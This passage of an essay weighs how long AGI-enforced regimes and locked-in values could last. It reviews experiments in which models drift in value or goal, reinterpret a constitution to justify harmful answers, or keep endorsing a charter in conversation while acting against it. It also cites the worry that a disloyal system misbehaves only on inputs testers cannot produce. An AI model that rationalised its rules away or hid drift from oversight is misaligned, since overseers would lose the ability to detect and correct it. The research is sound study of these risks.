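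Unrelated training can sometimes remove a value that a model acquired in earlier training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a small model on about 3,000 synthetic documents that linked AI with compassion for animals. It scored 77% on a test of such compassion, against 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. This advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of ordinary instruction training unrelated to animals. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that later training on harmless material also eroded a trained behaviour, though less so in a model that had first been trained on documents about the intended values. That result comes from a single training run.

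Training examples that conflict with a model's values change its behaviour faster. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained a model on 190 million tokens (words or pieces of words) about a fictional charter for choosing trading ships. They then gave it 8,192 practice cases in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. In later cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the practice cases with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%, yet the model trained on the altered set endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as the original did. A regime that tested its AI systems' loyalty by questioning them could miss this kind of drift.

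A model can also keep its rules but reinterpret them. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained models to follow a short constitution that included a rule against helping anyone cause serious harm. They then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests disguised as maths problems. Halfway through this training, the models answered 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the original model, which had never learned the constitution. By the end there was little difference. But in 92% of the cases where the constitution-trained models gave a harmful answer, they first reasoned that the rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the original model. One model reasoned that a shiv, an improvised knife, was "just a small weapon". Like Hillel's document for lenders, this kind of reinterpretation changes what a rule forbids without changing its text.

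Other experiments found more durable values. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues first rewarded a model for traits such as honesty and caution, then trained it to give bad medical advice. Its score on a general alignment test fell by 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a comparison model's fell by 0.36. The comparison model had gone through less reinforcement learning, so the extra training, rather than the traits it rewarded, may explain the difference. Khursheed and colleagues also cite Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, as evidence that the effects of training on constitutional documents can last through later reinforcement learning.

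The method of further training matters too. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues gave models political leanings of various strengths and then trained them on a balanced set of opinions. The leaning disappeared, however strong, when the models learned by imitating example answers, but most of it remained when they learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In *Value Drifts* (2025), preference training likewise made little difference to values that models had learned earlier by imitating examples. Trained values therefore do not fade at a single rate, even in one model.

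Unlike further training, long use usually leaves the model's weights unchanged. It changes the conversation or record of work that the model is given. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), every agent tested drifted from its assigned goal to some extent over more than 100,000 tokens. The agents in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) did better, and mostly kept to their goal of maximising profits in a simulated stock market when put under pressure. But when researchers gave them the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued its drift instead of correcting it.

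How far a model drifts from its persona can depend on the subject of a conversation as well as its length. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), models stayed close to their usual assistant persona during conversations of up to 15 turns about coding or writing, but moved much further from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI and self-awareness. This gives some support to the idea that a regime worried about drift would restrict philosophy. But in *ContextEcho* (2026), records of much longer coding sessions also caused substantial drift in some of the 23 models tested. Compressing the record didn't reliably undo the drift, but a single reminder of the intended persona largely did.

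These results partly support the idea of consulting reset copies. If only the conversation has drifted, a regime can discard it and start again from the stored weights. But the new copy needs a briefing, and a briefing written by drifted systems could pass the drift on, as happened with the stock-market agents. If further training has changed the weights, a reminder may not be enough. When Khursheed and colleagues reminded their models of the constitution after the opposing training, harmful answers remained far above their earlier level. The regime would then have to go back to an older copy and lose whatever the newer one had learned.

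The experiments are weaker evidence about how long an AGI-based institution would last. Several deliberately rewarded models for breaking their rules, which a regime in control of its own training would try to avoid. Most of the models in the training experiments were much smaller than the best current systems, and none was an AGI. Future designs might also separate goals from other knowledge far better. Still, the results are evidence against assuming that values stay fixed by default, since small amounts of conflicting data, or ordinary training on something else, can change them.

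The experiments don't give a hazard rate either, but researchers could in principle measure one, which historians can't do for million-year states. Suppose a regime retrains its AI systems once a year and wants to be 95% confident that each retraining has less than a 1 in a million chance of changing their values. It would need about three million trial retrainings without a failure. Digital systems make this many trials possible, at least for a rich regime. But the trials would have to resemble the real retrainings, including those half a million years later. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also warn that a disloyal system might misbehave only on inputs that its testers can't produce, and suggest combining tests with tools for reading the system's internal computations.

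### Adding up the hazards

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider the steps of their argument about preserving information and preventing outside disruption solid. They are somewhat less certain that AI systems can be given the right goals and will keep them. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they can't identify and exclude every possible source of drift. They are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so by stagnating completely. Leaving aliens aside, they think a trillion-year stable society is more likely than not to be possible. They call this at least plausible and give its feasibility "at least 20% subjective probability", which is not a forecast that anyone will build such a society.

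Reaching a trillion years requires removing nearly all risk, because hazards from separate causes add. If two causes act independently at constant rates h₁ and h₂, the chance of surviving both for t years is the product of the separate chances:

e^(−h₁t) × e^(−h₂t) = e^(−(h₁ + h₂)t).

Sandberg estimates that dictators rule for 12 years on average, and would rule for 16 if they didn't age. If the risk of losing power is constant, it is about 8.3% a year with ageing and 6.3% without. Curing ageing would therefore remove only about a quarter of the risk.

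When hazards differ greatly in size, the largest one determines the lifespan almost by itself. Suppose a regime faces an annual risk of 1 in a million from natural disasters, 1 in 10 million from value drift and 1 in a billion from lost data. Its mean lifespan is about 908,000 years. Making its data storage perfect would raise this to about 909,000 years, while halving the risk from disasters would raise it to about 1.66 million. Near-perfect error correction therefore adds little to the lifespan unless the other risks are also extremely low.

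If a regime still faces a 1-in-a-million risk of ending each year, it has a 37% chance of lasting a million years, but its chance of lasting a billion years is e^(−1,000), or about 1 in 10^434. An overlooked risk of that size would therefore leave million-year lock-in plausible but make billion-year lock-in practically impossible.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction or permanent collapse this century, or roughly 1 in a million a year. They argue that the risk to an AI civilisation would be much lower. Diseases wouldn't infect its machines. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten the whole world mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight for several years, and machines could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust cleared.

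At a constant yearly risk, a society would have an even chance of staying stable for a trillion years only if all its risks together came to less than about 1 in 1.4 trillion a year. Anyone who gives trillion-year stability a probability of at least 20% must therefore think it at least that likely that a society could get its combined risk that low, or keep reducing it fast enough as it aged. Errors in a well-designed archive can be far rarer than that, so the idea isn't absurd, but nobody has direct evidence of such a low rate for anything that has to learn and make decisions.

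### Rivals on Earth and beyond it

Competition between societies may be the hardest cause to remove. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky lists several other sources of change, including ageing, generational turnover, natural events and governments' limited control over their own societies. He thinks technology could greatly reduce all of these. But outsiders could still attack a government that had complete control over its own society, and better technology would help the attackers too.

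Karnofsky gives three reasons competition might end anyway. The first society to automate research might gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead within months and take control of the Earth. The major powers, fearing this, might divide up the galaxy and commit never to enter each other's territory. Or settlements in space might be much easier to defend than to attack. He describes himself as far from confident in his thinking on lock-in.

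Hanson is more sceptical that one power would take over. In his review of MacAskill, he says a world of many competing immortals is easy to imagine. He thinks only one scenario comes close to producing a permanent takeover, in which a single AI suddenly outgrows everyone else, and he has long doubted that this would happen. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman start from an institution that is already dominant, so they don't rely on a sudden takeover. They also suggest that rivals might create such an institution by agreement. Countries that don't trust each other could jointly design AI systems with a compromise set of goals, then give those systems the military power to enforce the compromise. This would help with the problem of countries breaking treaties. But each country would have to be sure that nobody had secretly altered the systems, and would have to give up power before seeing whether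 they worked.

Even if competition continued, it might not keep values changing. Hanson points out that "value lock-in" covers two processes. In one, a dominant power freezes its own values. In the other, many groups compete until the values that best help groups win become the most common. Karnofsky describes the second as a future in which hard-working, aggressive digital beings fill most of the galaxy. If their values stayed within that narrow range, that would also be value lock-in as defined here, although nobody would have chosen it. Competition is therefore a much bigger threat to a particular constitution than to lock-in. Hanson guesses that values would converge a lot faster if people gave central organisations the power to limit competition.

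Even a regime that controlled the Earth could eventually face competition from alien civilisations, which Hanson expects in roughly a billion years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think first contact is probably billions of years away, even on assumptions that make aliens fairly common. They consider aliens the most likely thing to upset an otherwise stable lock-in on that timescale. The aliens could already be stronger at first contact, but if territory in space proved easy to defend, each side might keep what it held, and the lock-in could continue within the regime's borders.

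This objection hardly affects a claim about the next few million years. It matters a great deal for a claim about the next trillion, although the danger would stop growing before then. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of space should leave only a few dozen of the nearest galaxies within reach of any civilisation. An institution that already controlled all of those galaxies would never meet an outside rival again, so it could change only from within.

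## Whether a regime could keep extending its own life

A regime that can use each safe period to secure a longer one doesn't have to remove every risk at the start. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill imagines the leaders of a new world government who will very probably stay in power for 10 years. They use those years to make another 20 very likely, then use the 20 to make another 40 very likely, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The name echoes longevity escape velocity, the idea that people could live indefinitely if medicine added more than a year to life expectancy every year.

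In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill adds that a group might at first secure only its own power and later start to fix particular laws or values. This doesn't require a grand plan. He concludes that the point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology to hold power indefinitely, and he thinks a group could probably already reach escape velocity.

### Seventeen stages to a million years

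Each step in MacAskill's example is very likely to succeed, but a long series of very likely steps can still be unlikely as a whole. Call each period a stage, and let pᵢ be the probability that the regime falls in stage i, given that it has survived the earlier ones. Its chance of surviving n stages is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

If the stages last 10, 20, 40 years and so on, the first n of them last 10 × (2ⁿ − 1) years in total. The regime therefore passes a million years in its 17th stage, a billion in its 27th and a trillion in its 37th.

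If the risk is 10% in every stage, the regime has a median lifespan of about 950 years and about a 17% chance of lasting a million years. It has no chance of lasting forever, because its probability of survival falls by a tenth with each stage and so approaches zero.

This is a power law lifespan. At the end of each stage,

S(t) = (1 + t/10)^(−0.152),

where 0.152 is −log₂ 0.9. A 50% risk per stage would give an exponent of 1, as in Gott's rule, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of lasting a million years. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how likely "very likely" is.

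Even a constant risk per stage assumes that the regime's yearly risk halves from each stage to the next, because each stage is twice as long as the last. A 10% risk over the first ten years is about 1% a year. The same risk over the 17th stage, which lasts some 655,000 years, is about 1 in 6 million a year.

Now suppose the risk also halves at each stage, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. The product of the survival chances levels off at about 81%, which is the regime's chance of never falling.

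The chance of never falling is the product of the chances of surviving each stage, 1 − p, where p is the risk at that stage. It is above zero only if the risks have a finite sum. Since 1 − p is never more than e^(−p), the product is at most e^(−sum), which is zero if the sum is infinite. The product is also at least 1 minus the sum, because the chance of falling at some stage can't exceed the separate risks added together. Here the risks add up to 20%, so the chance of never falling is between 80% and 82%.

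Ord discusses this kind of case in a footnote. Something is certain to end eventually only if its cumulative hazard, the area under its hazard curve, grows without limit. Otherwise it has some chance of lasting forever, and this chance rises the longer it survives. In the halving case, the cumulative hazard never exceeds 0.21. The regime's chance of never falling is 81% at its founding, 90% after ten years and 95% after thirty.

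A regime whose risk of ending keeps falling may still have no chance of lasting forever. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) considers an endless series of risks of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The chance of surviving the first n is 1/(n + 1), which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The third row of the next table uses a milder series of the same kind, in which the risk in stage i is 10% divided by i.

| Risk in each stage | A million years | A billion years | A trillion years | Forever |
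|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% every time | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 billion | None |
| 10% every time | 17% | 6% | 2% | None |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, … | 70% | 67% | 65% | None |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%, … | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |

The last two rows give completely different chances of lasting forever, but only slightly different chances of lasting a million years. Over the timescales in most claims about lock-in, the risks in the first few stages matter more than whether the whole series has a finite sum.

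Laplace's rule of succession also gives the risks 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, if a forecaster starts by treating every possible risk per stage as equally likely. The forecaster would then give a new regime a 1 in 18 chance of surviving 17 stages. If they counted years instead of stages, the same rule would give it about a one in a million chance of lasting a million years. Anyone who assumes escape velocity has therefore already decided that doublings are the right thing to count.

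### Wanting the next stage

MacAskill expects rulers to want to extend their control, because power helps them promote whatever they value and rivals may take it if they give it up. Doing so could even seem reckless to them, since a regime with very different values might follow. AGI would strengthen the motive. Rulers who could live indefinitely would benefit personally from staying in power, and they might want mass surveillance anyway to stop terrorists from making bioweapons.

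His historical examples are better evidence that rulers want this than that they can do it. Mary I of England had Protestants burned and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, but she died after five years on the throne, and Elizabeth I soon outlawed the Mass. Pol Pot was purging his party in 1978, and Vietnamese troops drove him from power in January 1979. The crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, did succeed, and Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350. But the Reformation split the western Church less than two centuries later.

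Rulers can also change what they want. A reader of *Bootstrapping to viatopia* commented that MacAskill's example keeps the leaders' motives constant while their power grows. If a regime stays in power by adopting new values, it survives the stage, but the value lock-in may have ended. The stage model therefore gives the lifespan of the values only if pᵢ includes the chance that the rulers abandon them.

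### Whether security carries over

Actions that protect a regime now can endanger it later. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models a dictator who can repress the opposition. Repression makes a challenge less likely in the next period, but it also gives the dictator a reputation that makes any successor more likely to execute them. The dictator then has more to lose from losing power.

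Fear of betrayal affects whom a dictator appoints. A competent adviser can tell when the regime is vulnerable, and so knows when they would benefit from betraying it. A less competent adviser can't tell, and so stays loyal but gives worse advice. Dictators who fear for their lives choose less competent advisers and then make disastrous mistakes. One of Egorov and Sonin's examples is the Argentine junta's 1982 invasion of the Falkland Islands, which led to the junta's fall.

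If this effect raised the risk by two percentage points with each successive stage, starting from 10%, the chance of surviving 17 stages would be about 0.5%, compared with 17% if the risk stayed at 10%. But the effect depends on advisers who might do well under a new government. If a regime's AI advisers had no such prospects, and it had managed to give them the right goals, it might not have to choose between competence and loyalty.

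In other cases, security does increase over time. In *Survival Strategies*, Eubanks (2008) describes protecting data by adding a backup drive every year and rebuilding any that fail. Even if each drive has a 50% chance of failing in a given year, the data have about a 29% chance of lasting forever. But extra drives, like stored copies of an AGI, don't protect against something that destroys them all at once.

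The product formula doesn't require the stages to be independent, since each pᵢ already takes survival so far into account, but a forecaster who multiplies the same average risk 17 times does assume independence. Suppose half of all regimes have a 20% risk of ending in every stage and the other half have none. The average risk for a new regime is 10%. Applying that risk to all 17 stages gives a 17% chance of surviving them, but the actual chance is 51%. Among regimes that survive six stages, the average risk is only 4%, because most of the riskier ones have ended. This drop could be mistaken for escape velocity, even though no regime has become safer.

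The stages can also share a hidden weakness. Suppose the AGI that enforces a constitution has a flaw that matters only in situations that first arise in the tenth stage. The regime would look safe for more than 5,000 years.

### Risks that keep coming back

If each stage lasts twice as long as the one before, a constant outside risk is more likely to cause failure in each successive stage. A yearly risk of 1 in a million adds almost nothing to the first stage, but it gives a 48% chance of failure in the 17th and over 99% in the 20th. The same risk would cut the chance of lasting a million years in the halving case from 81% to 30%.

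Succession works the same way if each change of ruler carries a fixed risk. With a new ruler every 20 years, the fifth stage contains eight successions and the 17th about 33,000. In Econlib's *What the Future* (2005), Caplan calls succession the key to how long totalitarian regimes last. He thinks that while freer countries exist, these regimes have to expose future leaders to outside influences to avoid falling dangerously behind, which may weaken their commitment to the system. He therefore sees the greatest dangers in any technology that solves the succession problem and in movement towards world government.

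MacAskill's example starts with a world government and, after AGI, could include rulers who never die, which would combine both of Caplan's dangers. But 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* describes serious obstacles to dominating much of the world and then eliminating competition, resistance and social change.

If several regimes try to secure their futures at once, one regime's success may cause another to fail. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* asked what would happen if several immortal institutions had conflicting values, and suggested natural selection would take over. The risk each regime faced at each stage would then depend on how fast its rivals were improving.

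### Complacency and rot

Eubanks argues that "complacency is the kiss of death", because lasting forever requires the yearly chance of survival to keep rising. A regime that has been safe for thousands of years may see little reason to make the next improvement, and its officials will have little practice with emergencies. Similarly, Hanson argues in *Will World Government Rot?*, published on Overcoming Bias, that as outside competition weakens, a large government becomes freer to suppress dissent and entrench itself, but its politics also turn towards internal conflict and private gain.

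Hanson worries most about growing complexity. When programmers adapt software to new features and machines, they tend to link parts that used to be separate. Each further change then takes more work, so they make fewer changes. They can tidy up the structure for a while, but they nearly always end up discarding a large system and writing a new one. Legal codes can deteriorate in a similar way. The emperor Justinian had the Roman legal code simplified, and *Code Rot* (Ho, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) describes how legal codes still degrade as provisions become obsolete or pile up until they no longer make practical sense.

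For a while, this kind of rot could look like lock-in, since a tangled system is hard to change. The regime is in danger when circumstances change and it can't adjust one rule without breaking others. Resetting its AI systems would erase what they had learned, but not the laws and precedents that had built up around them.

In *More Than Death, Fear Decay*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson notes that owners who spent enough could keep most cars and buildings in nearly original condition indefinitely, but that firms and legal systems decay as they adapt. He doesn't claim to know whether a world government would decay too, and asks whether keeping it simple and modular would be enough to prevent that.

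### The Constitution and the right to reopen it

MacAskill thinks the American Founding Fathers may already have started a process of this kind. He says the liberal values they wrote into the Constitution have lasted "in modified but recognisable form" for over 250 years, though the Constitution itself took effect in 1789 and is slightly younger than that. If the United States wins the race to superintelligence and AGI then enforces institutions based on those values, the founders will have steered the very long-term future in a direction they would have preferred.

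On the stage model's timetable, the Constitution is in its fifth stage, with twelve more before it passes a million years. It is also an example chosen after the fact, and most constitutions adopted since 1789 lasted less than twenty years. It's unclear that each period of its history made the next more secure, because its first seven decades ended in a civil war.

Whether the founders' values count as locked in depends on how those values are described. "Some form of liberal government" has lasted since 1789, but the values of a document that protected slavery and left states free to deny women the vote have not. Lock-in also requires that powerful actors be very unlikely to adopt other values later. Nobody could have claimed that of the United States in 1861, and the claim would be hard to defend today. If AGI one day enforced these values, the lock-in and its lifespan would start then,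 and the founders' work would be one of the causes.

Thomas Jefferson thought each generation had the right to choose its own form of government. Splitting Infinity's *Expiring Laws to Stop Legal Rot* quotes this view and proposes that every law expire after 20 years unless legislators pass it again. A constitution with a 95% chance of winning each such vote would have about an 8% chance of lasting 1,000 years. To have a 50% chance of lasting a million years, its chance of losing each vote would have to be below 1 in 72,000. As long as the votes are genuine, a fixed schedule prevents the stages between them from getting longer.

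MacAskill would like to use the escape-velocity dynamic to keep questions open. A country that leads in AI might pause development for a month, then decide it needs another month, and then several more. A global convention might write a constitution that lasts only a year, after which its members would renegotiate it. This way, people who aren't ready to commit to a long period of reflection could still end up having one.

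The same reader who commented on the leaders' motives objected that ever longer conventions would themselves be a gradual slide into lock-in. The objection is fair if each constitution lasts longer than the one before, because the intervals then grow as they do for MacAskill's rulers. It doesn't apply if people keep the right to reopen the constitution every year, however long they deliberate.

### A third of the variance

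MacAskill doesn't estimate how likely a regime is to reach escape velocity. His closest estimate is that the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, will fall by about a third this century. He isn't very confident that the events he has in mind, such as the creation of AGI-enforced institutions, will occur.

Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. If events this century shift the probabilities to about 79% and 21%, in either direction, the variance falls by a third. The expected fall is the same if there is a one in three chance that events this century settle the outcome completely, and the probabilities otherwise stay the same. MacAskill's figure is consistent with both cases, but only the second includes a point after which nothing can change the outcome.

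The estimate does assume that some effects last a very long time, but that doesn't require a lasting regime. Which country reaches superintelligence first, for example, could matter long after that country's regime has ended. A regime might also last a million years and barely affect the variance, because the regimes that could have ruled instead would have been about as good.

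## Combining the methods when any of them may be wrong

A new regime that faces a constant 1 in 200 risk of ending each year has practically no chance of lasting a million years. It has an 81% chance if the risk keeps halving, as in lock-in escape velocity. A forecaster who isn't sure which argument to trust can give some weight to each.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how to do this for risks such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth. If a safety report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, that is only the chance given that the report's argument is sound. Call the catastrophe X and the soundness of the argument A. The overall probability is

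P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

where the vertical bar means "given". Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The second term is then about one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure.

The blog post *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* applies the same reasoning to an election model that gives the incumbent more than a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. Most of the chance of an upset comes from the possibility that the model is wrong.

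Correcting for the chance that a method is wrong hardly changes a moderate estimate. It might turn 10% into 10.001%. But forecasts about lock-in are often extreme, and the correction can change those a lot. For example, the historical hazard rate gives a regime an e^(−5,000) chance of lasting a million years. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that this rate doesn't apply to an AGI-based institution, and that, in that case, the institution has a 1 in 1,000 chance of lasting a million years. Its overall chance of lasting that long is then about one in a million. The correction also lowers estimates of 100%, because an argument that a regime is certain to last may be wrong.

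### A 20% chance that the mechanism works

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AGI has removed every cause that could end a regime, so that its hazard is negligible. Otherwise the regime behaves like a past state with a mean lifespan of 200 years. Ord and colleagues find P(X | not A) the hardest term to estimate, and here the historical record supplies it. This is a simplification, since the argument about AGI could fail without making the regime an ordinary state. The survival function is

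S(t) = 0.2 + 0.8 × e^(−t/200).

If the regime survives for t years, the forecaster should raise the weight on the mechanism from 0.2 to 0.2/S(t).

| Years since founding | Chance of lasting this long | Weight on the mechanism if it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20% |
| 100 | 69% | 29% |
| 1,000 | 21% | 97% |
| 1,000,000 | 20% | Practically 100% |

Over the first century, the forecast depends mostly on the historical model. After a thousand years, it is only slightly higher than the weight the forecaster first gave the mechanism. If historians discovered that states last 400 years on average, the chance of surviving a century would rise from 69% to 82%, but the chance of lasting a million years would stay at 20% unless the forecaster also changed their mind about the mechanism.

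If the mechanism left even a risk of 1 in a million a year, that 20% would drop to about 7%.

In this example, people who start with very different weights come to agree fairly soon. The odds on the mechanism start at 1 to 4 and grow by a factor of e^(t/200) after t years, so they are even after 277 years. Someone who started with a weight of 1% would reach even odds after about 920 years, and someone who started at one in a million would after about 2,760. By contrast, the ignorance priors compared earlier were still far apart after 100,000 years.

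But agreement comes quickly only because there are two models. Suppose the forecaster gives 20% to the mechanism, 60% to the historical model and 20% to a third model, in which the regime has a mean lifespan of 10,000 years. After the regime has survived a thousand years, the mechanism has 52%, the third model 47% and the historical model 1%, so the regime has only a 52% chance of lasting another million years. A thousand years of survival is strong evidence against a mean lifespan of 200 years, but it does almost nothing to distinguish a mean of 10,000 years from a regime that lasts forever.

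The weight on the mechanism also depends on the pace of events. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note in their Forethought report that AGI could think much faster than humans, and that wars and shifts of power might speed up to match. If history ran 40 times faster, a state that would have lasted 200 years would last five. Surviving for 20 years would then raise that weight from 20% to 93%. If the rival model's lifespan were still 200 years, the same 20 years would raise it only to 22%.

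A founder won't know which rival is right. If the founder splits the remaining 80% equally between the two, 20 years of survival raises the weight on the mechanism to 35%, because ordinary slow history explains those years almost as well as the mechanism does. Watching other regimes could show which rival is right, since a world in which governments fall every five years is easy to recognise, but a world government would have no other regimes to watch.

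### Where the weight could come from

The 20% figure is only an illustration, although it happens to match the "at least 20%" that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give for the feasibility of a trillion-year society. If stability had a 20% chance of being feasible, and one in four serious attempts would then succeed, the weight for a particular regime would be 5%.

Writing on Econlib in 2008, Bryan Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last a thousand years or more, though he admitted that this involved guesswork. His estimate covers both whether such a government emerges and whether it lasts, so it would agree with the 21% in the table if the chance of emergence were about 24%.

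One can also estimate a weight from the chance of error in each step of the argument. Ord and colleagues did this for a safety analysis of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American accelerator. The analysis needed about 30 steps to put the risk below 2 in a billion a year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole analysis would have a 0.3% chance of containing one, far larger than the calculated risk.

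The steps in an argument for lock-in are much less certain. If an argument has ten steps and each has an 85% chance of being right, the whole argument has a 20% chance of being right. At 95% per step the chance is 60%, and at 70% it is 3%. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent. If AI systems turn out to be easy to control, several steps will probably hold at once, and the true figure will be higher than the product.

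Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, model and calculations, which helps identify what kind of mistake is likely. Calculations are the easiest part to check, but people still get them wrong. Studies of hospitals suggest that 1 to 2% of drug doses contain an error. For lock-in, the calculations include the arithmetic of error-correcting copies.

The list of causes that could end a regime is a model, and it can leave out a cause. In 1954, American physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, even though they understood the underlying physics and knew the stakes.

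A theory can also be wrong. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats it from inside. A forecaster can look for a missing item on a list, but can't do much about science that doesn't exist yet. In a forecast spanning a million years, both kinds of mistake seem much more likely than an arithmetic error.

More arguments don't always make a conclusion safer. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider used three arguments about black holes, each a backup for the one before. The first is that any black holes would evaporate. If they didn't, they probably couldn't shed their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made similar ones that visibly damaged stars. If they did shed their charge, the survival of dense stars shows that they would consume the Earth very slowly or not at all. The arguments for lock-in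 mostly don't back each other up. Each removes a different cause of collapse, so all of them have to succeed. For example, a regime whose AI rulers don't age could still be invaded. Backups do help where a regime has several defences against the same cause, such as resetting its AI systems and also having copies vote.

The weight given to history is also open to dispute. In an earlier Econlib post, Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by accident, which determines how much their record counts. In the Forethought essay on path-dependence, MacAskill answers people who expect the constant change of the past to continue by comparing history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably but always ends up in one slot. The comparison shows that past change doesn't guarantee future change. But the ball settles because of friction, and the things MacAskill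 suggests could slow change in history, such as immortal rulers and an end to new inventions, are the same ones the mechanism argument relies on. The comparison therefore isn't separate evidence for lock-in.

There is a good defence of using weights this rough, though some readers will feel they are worthless. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers a similar complaint about AI risk by pointing to the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger*, who also had no large statistical trials. Risk managers often have to take imprecise and contested probabilities from experts' qualitative judgements when doing nothing is also a choice. This argument supports using some weight, but it doesn't favour 20% over 5%.

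Extreme weights are harder to defend. The accelerator had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in its safety argument. The argument relied on the Earth's survival as evidence that such collisions are safe, but if they were dangerous, only people on lucky planets would be around to check. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument and still found the risk to be tiny. If specialists in a mature science can miss a gap like that, nobody should be 99.9% sure of an argument about how AI systems will behave in half a million years. A weight of one in a billion would require similar confidence that the argument fails.

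Even if no argument deserves complete confidence, a forecaster can give a tennis club only a minute chance of lasting a million years, because it has no plausible mechanism for doing so. Ord and colleagues answer a similar worry, that nobody could ever rule out a dropped pencil destroying the world, by arguing that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and people should take safety reports at face value, a reported risk of one in a billion would still rise to about one in ten million.

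### Who is asking, and when

The best method depends on what the forecaster can know, which changes over a regime's life.

| Forecaster | What they have to go on | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| A government considering a future lock-in | Records of past states and proposed designs | A weighted mixture of history and mechanism |
| The founders on the first day | Tests of the system, and who can alter it | The same mixture, with better-informed weights |
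| An official a century later | The threats that the regime has survived | The mixture, updated on survival |
| A historian after 100,000 years | A very long record | The Lindy effect for similar periods, mechanisms for longer ones |
| A visitor who arrives at an arbitrary time and knows only the regime's age | The age | Gott's rule |

The official should count the threats a regime has survived as well as the years, because survival without a challenge, as with the government under a foreign guarantee, is weak evidence that a regime is durable. The historian can be fairly confident that the hazard has been below about 1 in 33,000 a year, since at that rate a regime would have only a 5% chance of lasting 100,000 years. That is a good reason to expect the regime to last many thousands of years more, but it can't support a forecast of a billion years.

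Founders and later inhabitants can also reasonably disagree widely about the chance that the same kind of regime is permanent. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman observe that if a society has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will eventually enter one. Suppose ordinary regimes last 200 years on average and each new regime has a 1% chance of being permanent. The founders of a new regime should then put its chance of being permanent at 1%. But a permanent regime would take about 20,000 years to appear on average, so over a million years people would spend about 98% of the time living under one. Someone born at a random moment in that period should be almost sure that their regime is permanent, even before knowing its age.

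### Means and medians

Many decisions depend on how much good or harm a regime would do in total. If it does the same amount each year, the expected total is proportional to its mean duration. The next table shows the mean and median durations when the mechanism, if it works, makes a regime last exactly a million or exactly a billion years.

| Weight on the mechanism | Median lifespan | Mean if the mechanism gives a million years | Mean if it gives a billion years |
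|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 141 years | 10,200 years | 10 million years |
| 20% | 196 years | 200,000 years | 200 million years |
| 49% | 786 years | 490,000 years | 490 million years |
| 51% | A million or a billion years | 510,000 years | 510 million years |

The far tail determines almost all of the mean. At a weight of 20%, the historical model contributes 160 years and the mechanism contributes the rest. Refining the 160-year figure barely changes the total, but choosing a billion years instead of a million for the tail, perhaps with little thought, raises it about a thousandfold.

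Medians avoid this problem when the weight is well below 50%, but they don't show the possibility that people worry about most. They can also be unstable, since moving the weight from 49% to 51% raises the median from 786 years to at least a million.

### Events that cancel the effect

Even if a regime lasts, it may not make a lasting difference. Tarsney models this by comparing two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would provide about 10,000 extra years of healthy life. Research on pandemics would raise the chance that civilisation survives the next thousand years, by an amount that Tarsney deliberately sets low, at p = 2 in 100 trillion.

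Even if the research prevents a disaster, two kinds of later event could cancel the benefit. Another catastrophe might destroy civilisation anyway. Or, if civilisation had died out, another species or an alien civilisation might have taken its place. If these events occur at a constant rate r, the probability that the benefit remains after t years is e^(−rt).

In the simpler of Tarsney's two models, humanity stays on Earth and produces v = 6 billion years of healthy life annually. Adding up the expected benefit over time gives

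p × v × ∫ e^(−rt) dt ≈ p × v / r.

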